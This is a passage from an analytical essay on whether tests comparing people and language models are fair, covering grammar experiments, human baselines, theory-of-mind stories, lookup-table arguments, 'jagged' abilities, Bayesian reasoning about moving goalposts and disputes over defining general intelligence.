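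The students had hundreds of rounds of feedback, which gave them far more opportunity to learn the answer, and not just the task, than Chinchilla got from a handful of examples. When Lampinen reanalysed the students' results, they seemed to be close to chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after the practice session. A critic who dismisses Chinchilla's success because the examples taught it the answer should therefore dismiss the students' success too.

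Other differences in the procedure favoured the models. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second, followed by a blank screen, and couldn't look back. GPT-2 and Chinchilla can draw on every earlier word when they predict the next one. Students with the sentence on paper in front of them would probably have done better, so Chinchilla's higher score doesn't show that it understood grammar better than they did.

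The students' score also needs care. It counts the wrong verbs that they caught, and as many as two-thirds of the sentences contained a mistake of some kind. A student who had lost track of the sentence, but had noticed how common mistakes were, might guess "incorrect" two times out of three. That student would catch 67% of the wrong verbs without understanding any of them, so doing slightly better than 50% is weaker evidence than it seems. (The researchers report separately how often students rejected correct sentences, which is where this habit would show up.)

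The best evidence against the Italian network comes from inside it, not from the comparison with students. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues found that only a few of its 1,300 units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. In 20 networks of this kind, switching off two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy with plural subjects to chance. Once the outer subject had taken up these units, the network had no reliable way to track the inner one. The researchers had predicted its failure on this basis. They had no such explanation for GPT-2, so Lampinen's objection is much stronger there.

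### One sentence or two?

In a second dispute about grammar, each side accused the other of applying unequal standards. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models and 80 people the same question about 80 sentences: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" On some kinds of sentence, the models did barely better than chance. They also tended to say yes and often changed their answer when asked again. People were more accurate and more consistent.

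In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) argued that this test was not equal. In the original test, people pressed one of two keys, while the models answered freely and the researchers then sorted their answers into right and wrong. The models also had to know what "grammatically correct" means, an extra demand like those Hu and Frank had studied. Hu and colleagues instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability nearly every time, except when the sentences had clauses nested in the middle. People had judged those sentences correctly only 47.1% of the time.

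In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered that this gave the models an easier test than people, who had judged sentences one at a time, because the models only had to rank two. The critics therefore looked for a probability cut-off that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best one they could find classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another. The same models had scored 59% and 56% when they simply answered the question.

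The cut-off is a poor test of whether a model knows grammar, because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are. Suppose a model gives each word in a correct sentence a probability of one in ten, and a grammatical mistake makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. The model would then rank every pair correctly. But a correct sentence of 15 words would have a probability of 10^−15, and an incorrect one of ten words would have a probability 100 times higher, 10^−13, so no cut-off could sort both correctly.

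The critics are still right that ranking pairs is easier than judging single sentences, because whoever writes the partner sentence has already worked out where the grammatical problem lies. Someone who reads "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and has to say whether it is correct gets no such help. The results on pairs show that the models' probabilities are sensitive to grammar, but not that the models could judge single sentences as people had done.

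One side was trying to keep the test's procedure equal, and the other its demand. The procedure is the same if people and models get the same questions in the same form and answer in the same way. The demand is the same if they have to rely about equally on abilities other than the one being tested. Pressing a key for "correct" or "incorrect" requires very little of an adult beyond a sense of grammar, but answering the same question could require a lot more of a 2022 model. A test with the same procedure can show who is better at answering that question, but to find out who has the better grasp of grammar, we need a test that makes roughly the same demand, even if the procedures have to differ.

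One compromise is to give people the pairs too. The BLiMP paper, which introduced the grammar test with the leftmost-noun shortcut, had already done this with a different set of sentences. Millière reports that individual people chose the expected sentence 88.6% of the time, while GPT-2 gave it the higher probability 81.5% of the time. The procedures still weren't identical, because people had to state a choice, and nobody can read probabilities off a person. But adults can easily say which of two sentences sounds better, so this seems a fairer comparison than either side's in this dispute, though the shortcut could still raise GPT-2's score.

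Hu and colleagues also gave models the exact prompt that people had seen, including the instruction to choose one of two answers. The two older models still scored near chance, though one of them lost its bias towards "yes". GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Dentella and colleagues hadn't tested, did better than people. The critics suggested that these models might have seen the sentences online by then. That is possible, and testing the models on new sentences would have been the way to check.

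But doing better than people here partly means agreeing more often with the researchers who wrote the answer key. The key marks the sentence about Gary's driving as ungrammatical, but 43% of people accepted sentences like it. It also counts "themselves" as wrong for a single person, though many English speakers use it that way. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's wrong answers to performance factors, such as lapses of memory or attention. Hu and colleagues think many of these people spoke a slightly different English, in which case they hadn't made a mistake.

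### Asking what a sentence means

In a later experiment, the critics dropped the word "grammatical". Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, asked seven models and 400 people simple questions about who did what. For example, they had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy after being told that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". This is a good answer to the objection about extra demands, since chat models are built to answer questions.

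On average, the seven models did no better than chance, and people did much better. But the models' average is hard to interpret, because seven products don't represent a population the way 400 people do, and one of them, GPT-4, was right 83% of the time. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this complaint and compared GPT-4 with the best people, 51 of whom made no mistakes. That comparison is unfair too, because we should expect the best of 400 people to be very good. About seven in eight of the 400 made at least one mistake, as GPT-4 did.

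The models were also more accurate when they had to reply in one word than when they could write as much as they liked, while people did about equally well either way. Testing only the longer format would have shown a larger gap between people and models.

These scores come from language models released in 2024 or earlier, which developers have since replaced several times. The tendency to say yes seems to have weakened. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, which includes models up to OpenAI's o3, reports that newer models lean less towards "yes" on a set of medical questions. They scored lower on that set as a result, because "yes" was the right answer unusually often. A test with equal numbers of each answer wouldn't have rewarded the older models' bias.

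Researchers designing newer tests still have to decide what to keep equal. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a summary of her 2025 keynote at the NeurIPS conference, describes puzzles in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. People see the colours, but models do badly with pictures of the grids, so researchers give them rows of numbers, with 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on.

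Replacing colours with numbers is a sensible allowance for a model's weak vision if the aim is to test abstract reasoning. But it changes the puzzle, because numbers have an order and colours don't, so a model could find patterns that no person would see. Mitchell's group checked for this by asking for the rule as well as the answer. When o3 and two other reasoning models produced the right grid, they also stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Scoring only the grids would have missed this difference.

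### Which people, and under what conditions?

A comparison also needs a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that researchers scrutinize machines' scores but pay little attention to how the human participants were chosen and scored. Many tests of "human-like" AI don't include any people.

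Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) show how misleading that can be in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgment and theory of mind, and gave them to 117 people recruited online. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The official answer for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", is "unsupportive", but people rated the remark's supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

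A model that scored 100% on this benchmark would be less like people than one that scored 45%. The perfect score wouldn't show that the model understood support better than people do, because there may be no right answer apart from what people think. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the whole spread of human answers on questions like these. They accept that this doesn't suit subjects like mathematics, where most people can be wrong.

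The right human comparison group depends on the claim being tested. Milan psychology students are a reasonable choice for studying how Italian speakers process nested clauses, but a poor one for deciding whether a program can replace a professional editor. *Language models and psychological sciences* argues that a model of human psychology should make the mistakes that ordinary people make, whereas an assistant should make as few as possible. Even easy questions need a human baseline. The paper mentions a finding that about 20% of people think 400 is "more even" than 798, though they may still know that both numbers are even.

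The number of people needed also depends on the claim. Ying and colleagues collected 2,685 responses to 270 questions, about ten per question. That is plenty for an average across nine benchmarks. But if seven out of ten people give the same answer, the true share among people like them could easily be anywhere between 40% and 90%. Checking whether a model matches the spread of human opinion on single questions, as Ying and colleagues recommend, will require many more people per question.

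Pay and practice affect how hard people try and how well they understand the task. The Milan students took part for course credit. They made a few mistakes on the easy sentences, where the network made almost none, and Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues put this down to "occasional lapses of attention". That is probably right, but a similar explanation for a machine's mistakes would need support from an experiment. The researchers could have offered some students a bonus for accuracy and seen whether the mistakes disappeared.

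Time and tools can change the result as much as practice can. People who saw each word for a quarter of a second are a fair baseline for a network that reads word by word and can't go back, but not for a model that can reread the sentence and write pages of working. It is often best to report more than one human baseline, for example with and without paper, and to test the model with and without room to write out its steps. Readers can then see how much of the gap between people and the model depends on the conditions.

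Finally, researchers have to decide what to do with answers that don't fit the format. In the rerun by Hu and colleagues, models had to reply C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. About 4% of the older models' replies fitted neither. The critics found in the raw answers that one model had replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which had counted as a C. They would have marked it wrong, since nobody would accept such an answer from a person. But people couldn't have given one, because they had only two keys to press.

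The right rule again depends on the claim. An answer in the wrong format is a failure if the job is to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence about a model's grammar. The choice of rule also matters more when scores are close. If a model gets 60% of its usable answers right and 4% of its replies are unusable, counting those as wrong lowers its score to 57.6%. A drop of that size hardly matters for a model near chance, but it could put the model behind people who scored 59%. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the rule before they see the answers and also reporting the score under the other rule.

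## Can the same result mean different things for a person and a machine?

A home pregnancy test detects a hormone. In a woman, a positive result usually means she is pregnant, but in a man it can be a sign of testicular cancer. The meaning of the result depends on who took the test, so a positive result in a man doesn't show that the test is useless for women.

The best argument for treating people and machines unequally is that even when both take a test of some mental ability on fair terms and get the same score, that score may be good evidence of the ability in the person but poor evidence of it in the machine.

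### Kosinski's dilemma

Kosinski reported that the models succeeded on stories about false beliefs. In Ullman's paraphrase, he argued that we should either accept these stories as valid tests of theory of mind and concede that the models now have it, or re-examine the tests and perhaps scrap them. Kosinski chose the first option.

Ullman first answered that GPT-3.5 hadn't really passed, since small changes to the stories made it fail. Later models might well pass the altered stories too, so Ullman also gave a second answer that doesn't depend on any model failing. The tests can be valid for children and still tell us little about an LLM, because we judge what others are thinking partly by what we know about how they reach their answers. A child has encountered far less language than an LLM, and we have reason to think the two are built differently. Ullman gives the example of a recorded message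 that says "have a nice day" whenever a detector is triggered. We can ignore the recording, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same thing and meant it.

Ullman seems right that the dilemma is false, because it assumes that a test's validity doesn't depend on who takes it. The test would also be a poor one for a child who had read thousands of false-belief stories with the answers. So the same rule applies to children and machines, though it can lead to different conclusions about them. Psychologists rarely have to mention it because children don't prepare like this.

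Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point about the bar exam in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). People who design tests for humans assume that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A human programmer's score would hardly depend on a problem's publication date.

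Ullman also recommends starting from a strong presumption that LLMs lack theory of mind, because people tend to see minds where there are none. This is a good reason to distrust the impression a model makes in conversation, but a weaker reason to distrust a count of its right answers. Ullman's better reason for doubting the count is that a model may have learned from so many examples that any new story resembles some of them, so it could answer correctly without working out what anybody believes.

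### A machine with every answer ready

Ullman cites a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes an extreme case of stored answers. Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour and store them all in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and does the same again. The machine would sound sensible for the whole hour, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

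Nobody could build this machine. If the judge had 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn and took 20 turns, the machine would need replies for 1,000^20, or 10^60, different sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. If it is, good behaviour can't guarantee intelligence, and we also have to ask how the machine produced it.

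A complete table of answers is physically impossible, so a long and unpredictable conversation is strong evidence, though not proof, that a model isn't using one. Stored answers more plausibly explain success on short, famous tests such as the classic false-belief stories.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* that also replies to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from what we know about how LLMs work. Vannacci accuses them of comparing people and LLMs by their outputs as if both were black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers know that an LLM works by statistically optimised prediction of tokens, and Vannacci thinks this explains its behaviour with no need to mention intelligence.

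Knowing that developers trained a network to predict tokens doesn't tell us what method it learned for predicting them. The same training could lead it to memorise a table of sums or learn a general method of addition. Vannacci would accept that a system was intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. That standard seems wrong, because if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, we wouldn't decide that people had never been intelligent.

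### What a pass predicts

Employers care about the bar exam because people who pass it can probably do other legal work. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. According to Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review, one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI systems, whose abilities are "jagged", meaning excellent on some problems and surprisingly bad on others like them. If so, we can infer less about a model's other abilities from a pass than we could about a person's.

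GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, seems to be an example. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Yet the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model finds it extremely hard to tell what a user wants it to do. That is one commentator's view, but we would be surprised to hear the same complaint about a human security expert who could break into that network.

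Benchmarks can also be a poor guide to ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that its agents are much better at some tasks than others. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

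These differences don't by themselves show that the agents are more uneven than people. A new employee would probably also find it easier to watch a training run than to write serving code. To show that an agent's abilities are unusually uneven, we would need a pair of tasks where people who can do the first can nearly always do the second, but the agent can do only the first.

Research judgement might provide such a pair. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, a separate coding agent ran the experiments, and the models drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers had preferred. Fable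 5, the best model, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The other models, including Opus 5, scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing.

We would expect a person who designed better experiments than the experts did to be good at recognising a promising proposal. But the comparison is imperfect, because Opus 5.5 wasn't among the models that Baig and colleagues tested, and safety proposals are only one kind of research. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

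The test conditions may also have hurt both human and AI performance. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered it, which seems more like a specific flaw in judgement than a complete lack of it.

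### What follows for odd failures

If abilities are less closely connected in models than in people, a strange failure deserves more attention when it comes from a model. Suppose that 95% of people who pass an exam can also do a related everyday task, but only 60% of models that pass can do it. Suppose also that people and models with the ability to do the task still fail one time in 20, while those without it fail every time. After a single failure, there is still a 49% chance that the person can do the task, but only a 7% chance that the model can.

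These percentages are invented, but they show how the same mistake can fairly count for more against a machine. "People fail at that too" is a weaker reply here, because we have other reasons to think a person's failure was a slip, while a model's failure may mark the limit of what its training covered. Testers should try similar questions to find out whether it does.

Jaggedness also limits what critics can infer from a failure. If a model's success at mathematics is weak evidence about its common sense, then its failure with the car wash is weak evidence about its mathematics. A critic applies a double standard by using jaggedness to dismiss successes while treating each failure as a sign of what the model is like in general.

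### Adding with angles

Millière and Rathkopf accept that a system's method matters, but they object to the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better. They call this assumption "mechanistic chauvinism".

The small network that learned to add as on a clock used a general method very unlike a child's. Nanda and colleagues found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles using trigonometry. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The method worked for pairs of numbers that weren't in the network's training data. The researchers also removed parts of the calculation to check that the network's answers depended on it. It would be odd to say that this network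 couldn't add on a clock just because nobody learns to do it with sines and cosines.

Walter Quattrociocchi, one of Marcus's co-authors on the reply to Chen and colleagues, comes close to mechanistic chauvinism in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), concluding that "where a human judges, a model correlates". The conclusion draws on a study in which Quattrociocchi's team asked 50 people and six LLMs to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but the people referred to facts, past events and their own experience, while the models' justifications followed patterns in language.

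The experiment is relevant to whether models judge credibility the way people do, although a written justification can be a poor guide to how a person or a model reached a rating. It doesn't show that models can't judge credibility. To test that, the researchers could invent a respectable-sounding news outlet, give the model facts that contradict the outlet's reports, and see whether the model still trusts it. A model that relies only on how credible sources usually sound should keep trusting the outlet.

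Quattrociocchi also asks us to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has only read millions of patient reports. Most of us would be uneasy about this doctor, and one good reason is that the doctor might go wrong with patients unlike any in the reports. We could test this prediction by seeing how the doctor did with unusual patients. If the doctor did as well as experienced colleagues, we could still call the method strange, but we couldn't say that it didn't work.

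Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thinking is the only proper standard for judging LLMs, since people are the only undisputed case of thinking that works through language, and LLMs learn from what people have written. They reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking but shouldn't become a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability included facts about the brain, no computer could have it, and testing computers for it would be pointless.

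Ullman believes that any human mental ability could in principle exist in silicon, and Block allowed that creatures could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, so neither is guilty of mechanistic chauvinism. They object to stored answers because somebody had to supply them in advance, and Millière and Rathkopf aren't impressed by stored answers either. The remaining dispute is mostly about how suspicious to be of a system before anyone knows how it works.

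### How evidence can move a sceptic

Background knowledge affects the estimate, made before the test, of how likely the system is to have the ability. It also affects the estimate of how likely the system would be to pass without the ability. People argue more about the first estimate, but the second often matters more.

Suppose that a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has theory of mind, while someone more sympathetic says 50%. They give it false-belief stories with two possible answers. Both expect a model with theory of mind to get 90% of the stories right. On completely new stories, a model without it would have to guess and would get 50% right. On familiar stories, it would get 85% right from memory. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the model has theory of mind:

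| Result | Sceptic | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1% | 50% |
| 20 familiar stories right | 3% | 76% |
| 10 new stories right | 78% | 99.7% |
| 20 new stories right | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The sceptic and the sympathiser are still far apart after 20 familiar stories, but almost agree after 20 new ones. Starting at 1% therefore isn't unfair, provided that the sceptic accepts what good evidence implies. The sympathiser has to accept it too, and three failures in a row on new stories would lower the sympathiser's estimate from 50% to just under 1%.

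The table assumes that each story is a separate test. If a single shortcut solved every story, 20 right answers would be little better evidence than one, so the stories should differ in more than their names and objects. Researchers could also study the inside of the model. They might find that it keeps a record of what each character has seen, and that altering the record changes the model's answers as predicted. That would be hard to explain if the model were only matching each story to similar ones.

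A sceptic could dismiss every success by deciding afterwards that a system without theory of mind would have passed that test too. This is sometimes true, as with the familiar stories, but the sceptic needs a reason to believe it other than the fact that the model passed.

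## Is it unfair to change the test after a machine passes it?

Critics of AI have often decided that a test was too easy just after a machine passed it. People had long treated chess as a mark of intelligence when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Critics replied that Deep Blue had won by brute force, without understanding anything. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for this habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the best-known version of the complaint, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

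Anyone who predicted before 1997 that no computer would ever beat the world chess champion should admit they were wrong, whatever they now think of chess. But a person who said that only an intelligent machine could do it was making a claim about chess, and may have good reason to give it up. The psychologist Steven Pinker kept his prediction separate from his standard in an exchange about GPT-3. He doubted that later models would stop making the blunders that Marcus and Ernest Davis had pointed out, but added that even if they did, it wouldn't show that they were approaching AGI. If later models avoid those blunders, his doubt was misplaced, but he can still deny that they are approaching AGI without changing his standard.

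Bayes' rule shows when it is reasonable to conclude that a test was flawed. Suppose that before the match, a sceptic thought there was a 1% chance that Deep Blue had general intelligence and an 80% chance that beating a champion required it. Suppose also that Deep Blue had a 50% chance of winning if it was intelligent or if winning didn't require intelligence, and no chance otherwise. After the win, the sceptic should think there is about a 5% chance that Deep Blue is intelligent and about a 4% chance that beating a champion requires intelligence. The evidence therefore supports the sceptic's change of mind about the test, even though it looks like moving the goalposts.

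The result depends on the 1% starting probability that Deep Blue was intelligent. Someone who started at 50% should end up 83% sure that Deep Blue was intelligent, and still 67% sure that chess required intelligence. Starting at 1% was reasonable for Deep Blue because it could only play chess. A sceptic who starts at 1% just because the candidate is a machine will also end up rejecting the test, but with much less justification.

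Blaming the test also becomes harder with each test a machine passes. If one machine passes three unrelated tests, and the sceptic was 80% sure of each, the chance that it is intelligent rises from 1% to 56%. After five tests it is 97%. In the past, a different machine usually passed each test. Deep Blue, for example, couldn't have sat a law exam. A single LLM can pass a law exam, write programs and prove theorems. But the calculation fails if the model learned the answers to all its exams from the same training data.

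### Good reasons to replace a test

A critic can fairly drop a test if its answers have leaked, if a shortcut gives full marks, or if it never measured what people said it did. Each is a claim about the test that others can check, for example by trying new questions or removing the shortcut.

The Turing test may never have measured what people said it did. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans, notes Johnson, writing for the University of California. The people all had human intelligence, so if a machine can beat them at seeming human, the judges must be responding to something else. Marcus and his co-authors write that an earlier chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges.

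Critics who gave these reasons before any LLM passed the test haven't changed their standard. In 1981, for example, Ned Block described his machine with a stored reply for every conversation. The charge of moving the goalposts applies only to people who accepted the test until a machine passed it, so anyone who makes the charge should name them and quote what they said earlier.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers designed LLMs to produce the signals people take for thought, and that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. This is a good objection to conversation as a test, since developers train LLMs to write like people. It is a much weaker objection to mathematical proof as a test, because a proof can sound like a mathematician's work and still be wrong.

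Some critics reject benchmarks altogether. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) concludes that nobody should treat benchmark scores as a reliable guide to an LLM's general abilities. Anyone who accepts this should be equally reluctant to cite a low score as proof that LLMs lack general intelligence.

### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro tries to identify when replacing tests becomes a refusal to learn from them. The pattern he describes has three parts. Someone is already convinced that a certain kind of thing can't have some ability. The thing then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The person redescribes what it did, for instance as imitation, so that the conviction survives. Gilestro accepts that each part can be reasonable by itself, but they form a trap when no possible evidence could change the person's mind.

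Gilestro offers seven tests for recognising it. Failing any one structural test is enough, but failing a symptomatic test counts only if the critic does so routinely.

| Kind | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Falsifiability | The critic can't name any evidence that would change their mind |
| Structural | Invisible absence | The critic says that something is missing, but nothing could detect it |
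| Structural | Ontological precedence | The conclusion follows from what the thing is, whatever it does |
| Symptomatic | Consistency | The critic wouldn't apply the standard to people |
| Symptomatic | Goalposts | The critic drops a criterion once a machine meets it |
| Symptomatic | Mechanism | The critic dismisses a performance because of how the machine produced it |
| Symptomatic | Contamination | The critic treats learning from data as disqualifying, though people also learn |

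Gilestro also challenges sceptics to imagine that LLMs keep improving until they match or beat human experts on new tasks of every kind, and to say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. Their answer must be a test that somebody could run and measure, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. They must choose the test in advance and accept the result.

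The study of news sources by Quattrociocchi's team is one of Gilestro's examples. By Gilestro's account, the models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Yet the researchers described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, and the people's failure as the use of "different and less consistent indicators". If the question is who judges sources more accurately, this looks like a double standard. But the models may have read about these outlets, or even seen their ratings, in training, so it is legitimate to worry that the answers leaked.

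### Crows, bees and a poet

Gilestro finds the same pattern in research on animals. De Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" in 1999 for rejecting in advance the idea that animals have human-like mental features. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another. According to Gilestro, sceptics attributed this first to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialised adaptation, and took decades to accept that crows reason about causes.

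In a 2017 experiment by Loukola and colleagues, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward. On their own turn, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the demonstrator move one further away. Bees that merely copied what they saw would have chosen the far ball, so the experiment is evidence against the simplest version of "it's only imitation".

The third example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772, printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written the poems. Gilestro, citing a book by Henry Louis Gates Jr., reports that eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and signed a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet".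 Gilestro stresses that the comparison concerns only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing in the argument about LLMs is comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved people.

The printers and Jefferson made different mistakes. The printers applied a double standard, because white poets didn't normally have to prove that they had written their own work, but they at least doubted something that evidence could settle. Jefferson accepted that the poems existed but didn't say what a real poet would have written instead. A critic who asks whether a model copied its answer is raising the same kind of doubt as the printers, which is fair if the critic would also raise it about a person who might have copied. A critic makes Jefferson's mistake by accepting that the answer is new and correct but denying that it is "real" reasoning, without saying what real reasoning would look like.

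### What a critic could answer

A critic could point out that Gilestro chose cases in which the sceptics were wrong. Early in the twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it was reacting to people's unconscious movements. Scepticism about animals has been right as well as wrong, which is a reason to run experiments like those on Hans and the bees, but not a guide to what to believe before running them.

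De Waal's argument also doesn't transfer easily to machines. As Gilestro quotes it, it applies when "two related species act similarly under similar circumstances". Chimpanzees and people probably behave alike because they inherited similar brains, whereas LLMs resemble people because they learned from what people wrote. Imitation is therefore a more plausible explanation of the resemblance for LLMs than for chimpanzees.

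Demanding a criterion fixed in advance is also a little too strict. Nobody in 1990 could be certain how much chess would reveal about a machine, and people learned something about chess from Deep Blue. A sceptic need only say which results would raise their estimate, and roughly by how much, without naming one decisive test. A sceptic who gives up a criterion should explain what was wrong with it and stop using it for people and animals too, unless there is reason to think it works better for them.

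Finally, a critic might be talking about what intelligence is. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates this question from how to detect intelligence. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues, in Gilestro's reconstruction, that intelligence requires processing meanings, and that LLMs lack it because they process only the form of texts. Gilestro objects that nothing an LLM did could count against this argument. Definitions aren't supposed to be falsifiable, but the claim that LLMs process only form isn't a definition and needs evidence. We also can't predict from a definition alone what LLMs will be able to do next year.

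The philosopher Tim Maudlin faced a version of Gilestro's challenge in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough to show that something like an LLM was intelligent. Maudlin said no, because a large enough table of stored answers could perform just as well. He does accept evidence about how a system came about and how it works, but he didn't say what evidence of that kind would persuade him that an LLM was intelligent. He also said LLMs show that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the visible universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which was the question.

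Vannacci did set a criterion in advance, which is that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour. But it's hard to think of an experiment that would show this, and nobody requires crows to meet the same criterion.

### Who changed the definition of general intelligence?

Vannacci's letter to *Nature* replied to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson, they grade the evidence in three levels. The first is holding an adequate conversation. The second includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people manage it. They say LLMs have reached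 the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

Chen and colleagues then argue that the usual objections rest on requirements that we don't apply to people, or that have nothing to do with intelligence. LLMs make things up, but people have false memories. LLMs have no bodies, but nobody doubted the intelligence of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move. LLMs don't set their own goals, but we would still call an oracle intelligent if it answered questions only when asked.

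Marcus and his co-authors reply that the enthusiasts changed the standard. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that some people have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments.

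Marcus and his co-authors are right that the 2007 definition asks for more than success on a fixed list of tests. But Gilestro uses the same definition and thinks that systems built on LLMs can meet it. Since both sides use the same definition, one can't have weakened it while the other kept it, so much of this disagreement must be about the evidence. Marcus and his co-authors also object that today's models lack lasting goals, but the 2007 definition, as they report it, doesn't require a system to choose its own goals.

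Chen and colleagues seem to loosen their standard as they go. They begin with "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but later ask only for "sufficient breadth and depth" of ability, judged against clear cases such as people. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, also noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require the human tasks that involve a body. They could reasonably leave those tasks out, but they would then be using a different definition from the one they started with.

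Marcus and his co-authors aren't entirely consistent either. They complain that some people define AGI in economic terms, then argue that AGI hasn't arrived partly because few firms report meaningful returns from AI. Low returns might be evidence that the models are unreliable, but they could also mean that firms are slow to reorganise. Their demand for reliability is also open to dispute. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which made the same claim before Chen and colleagues did, compares LLMs with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far less reliable than a modern one but already general-purpose. On that view, a system can be general and still make a lot of mistakes.

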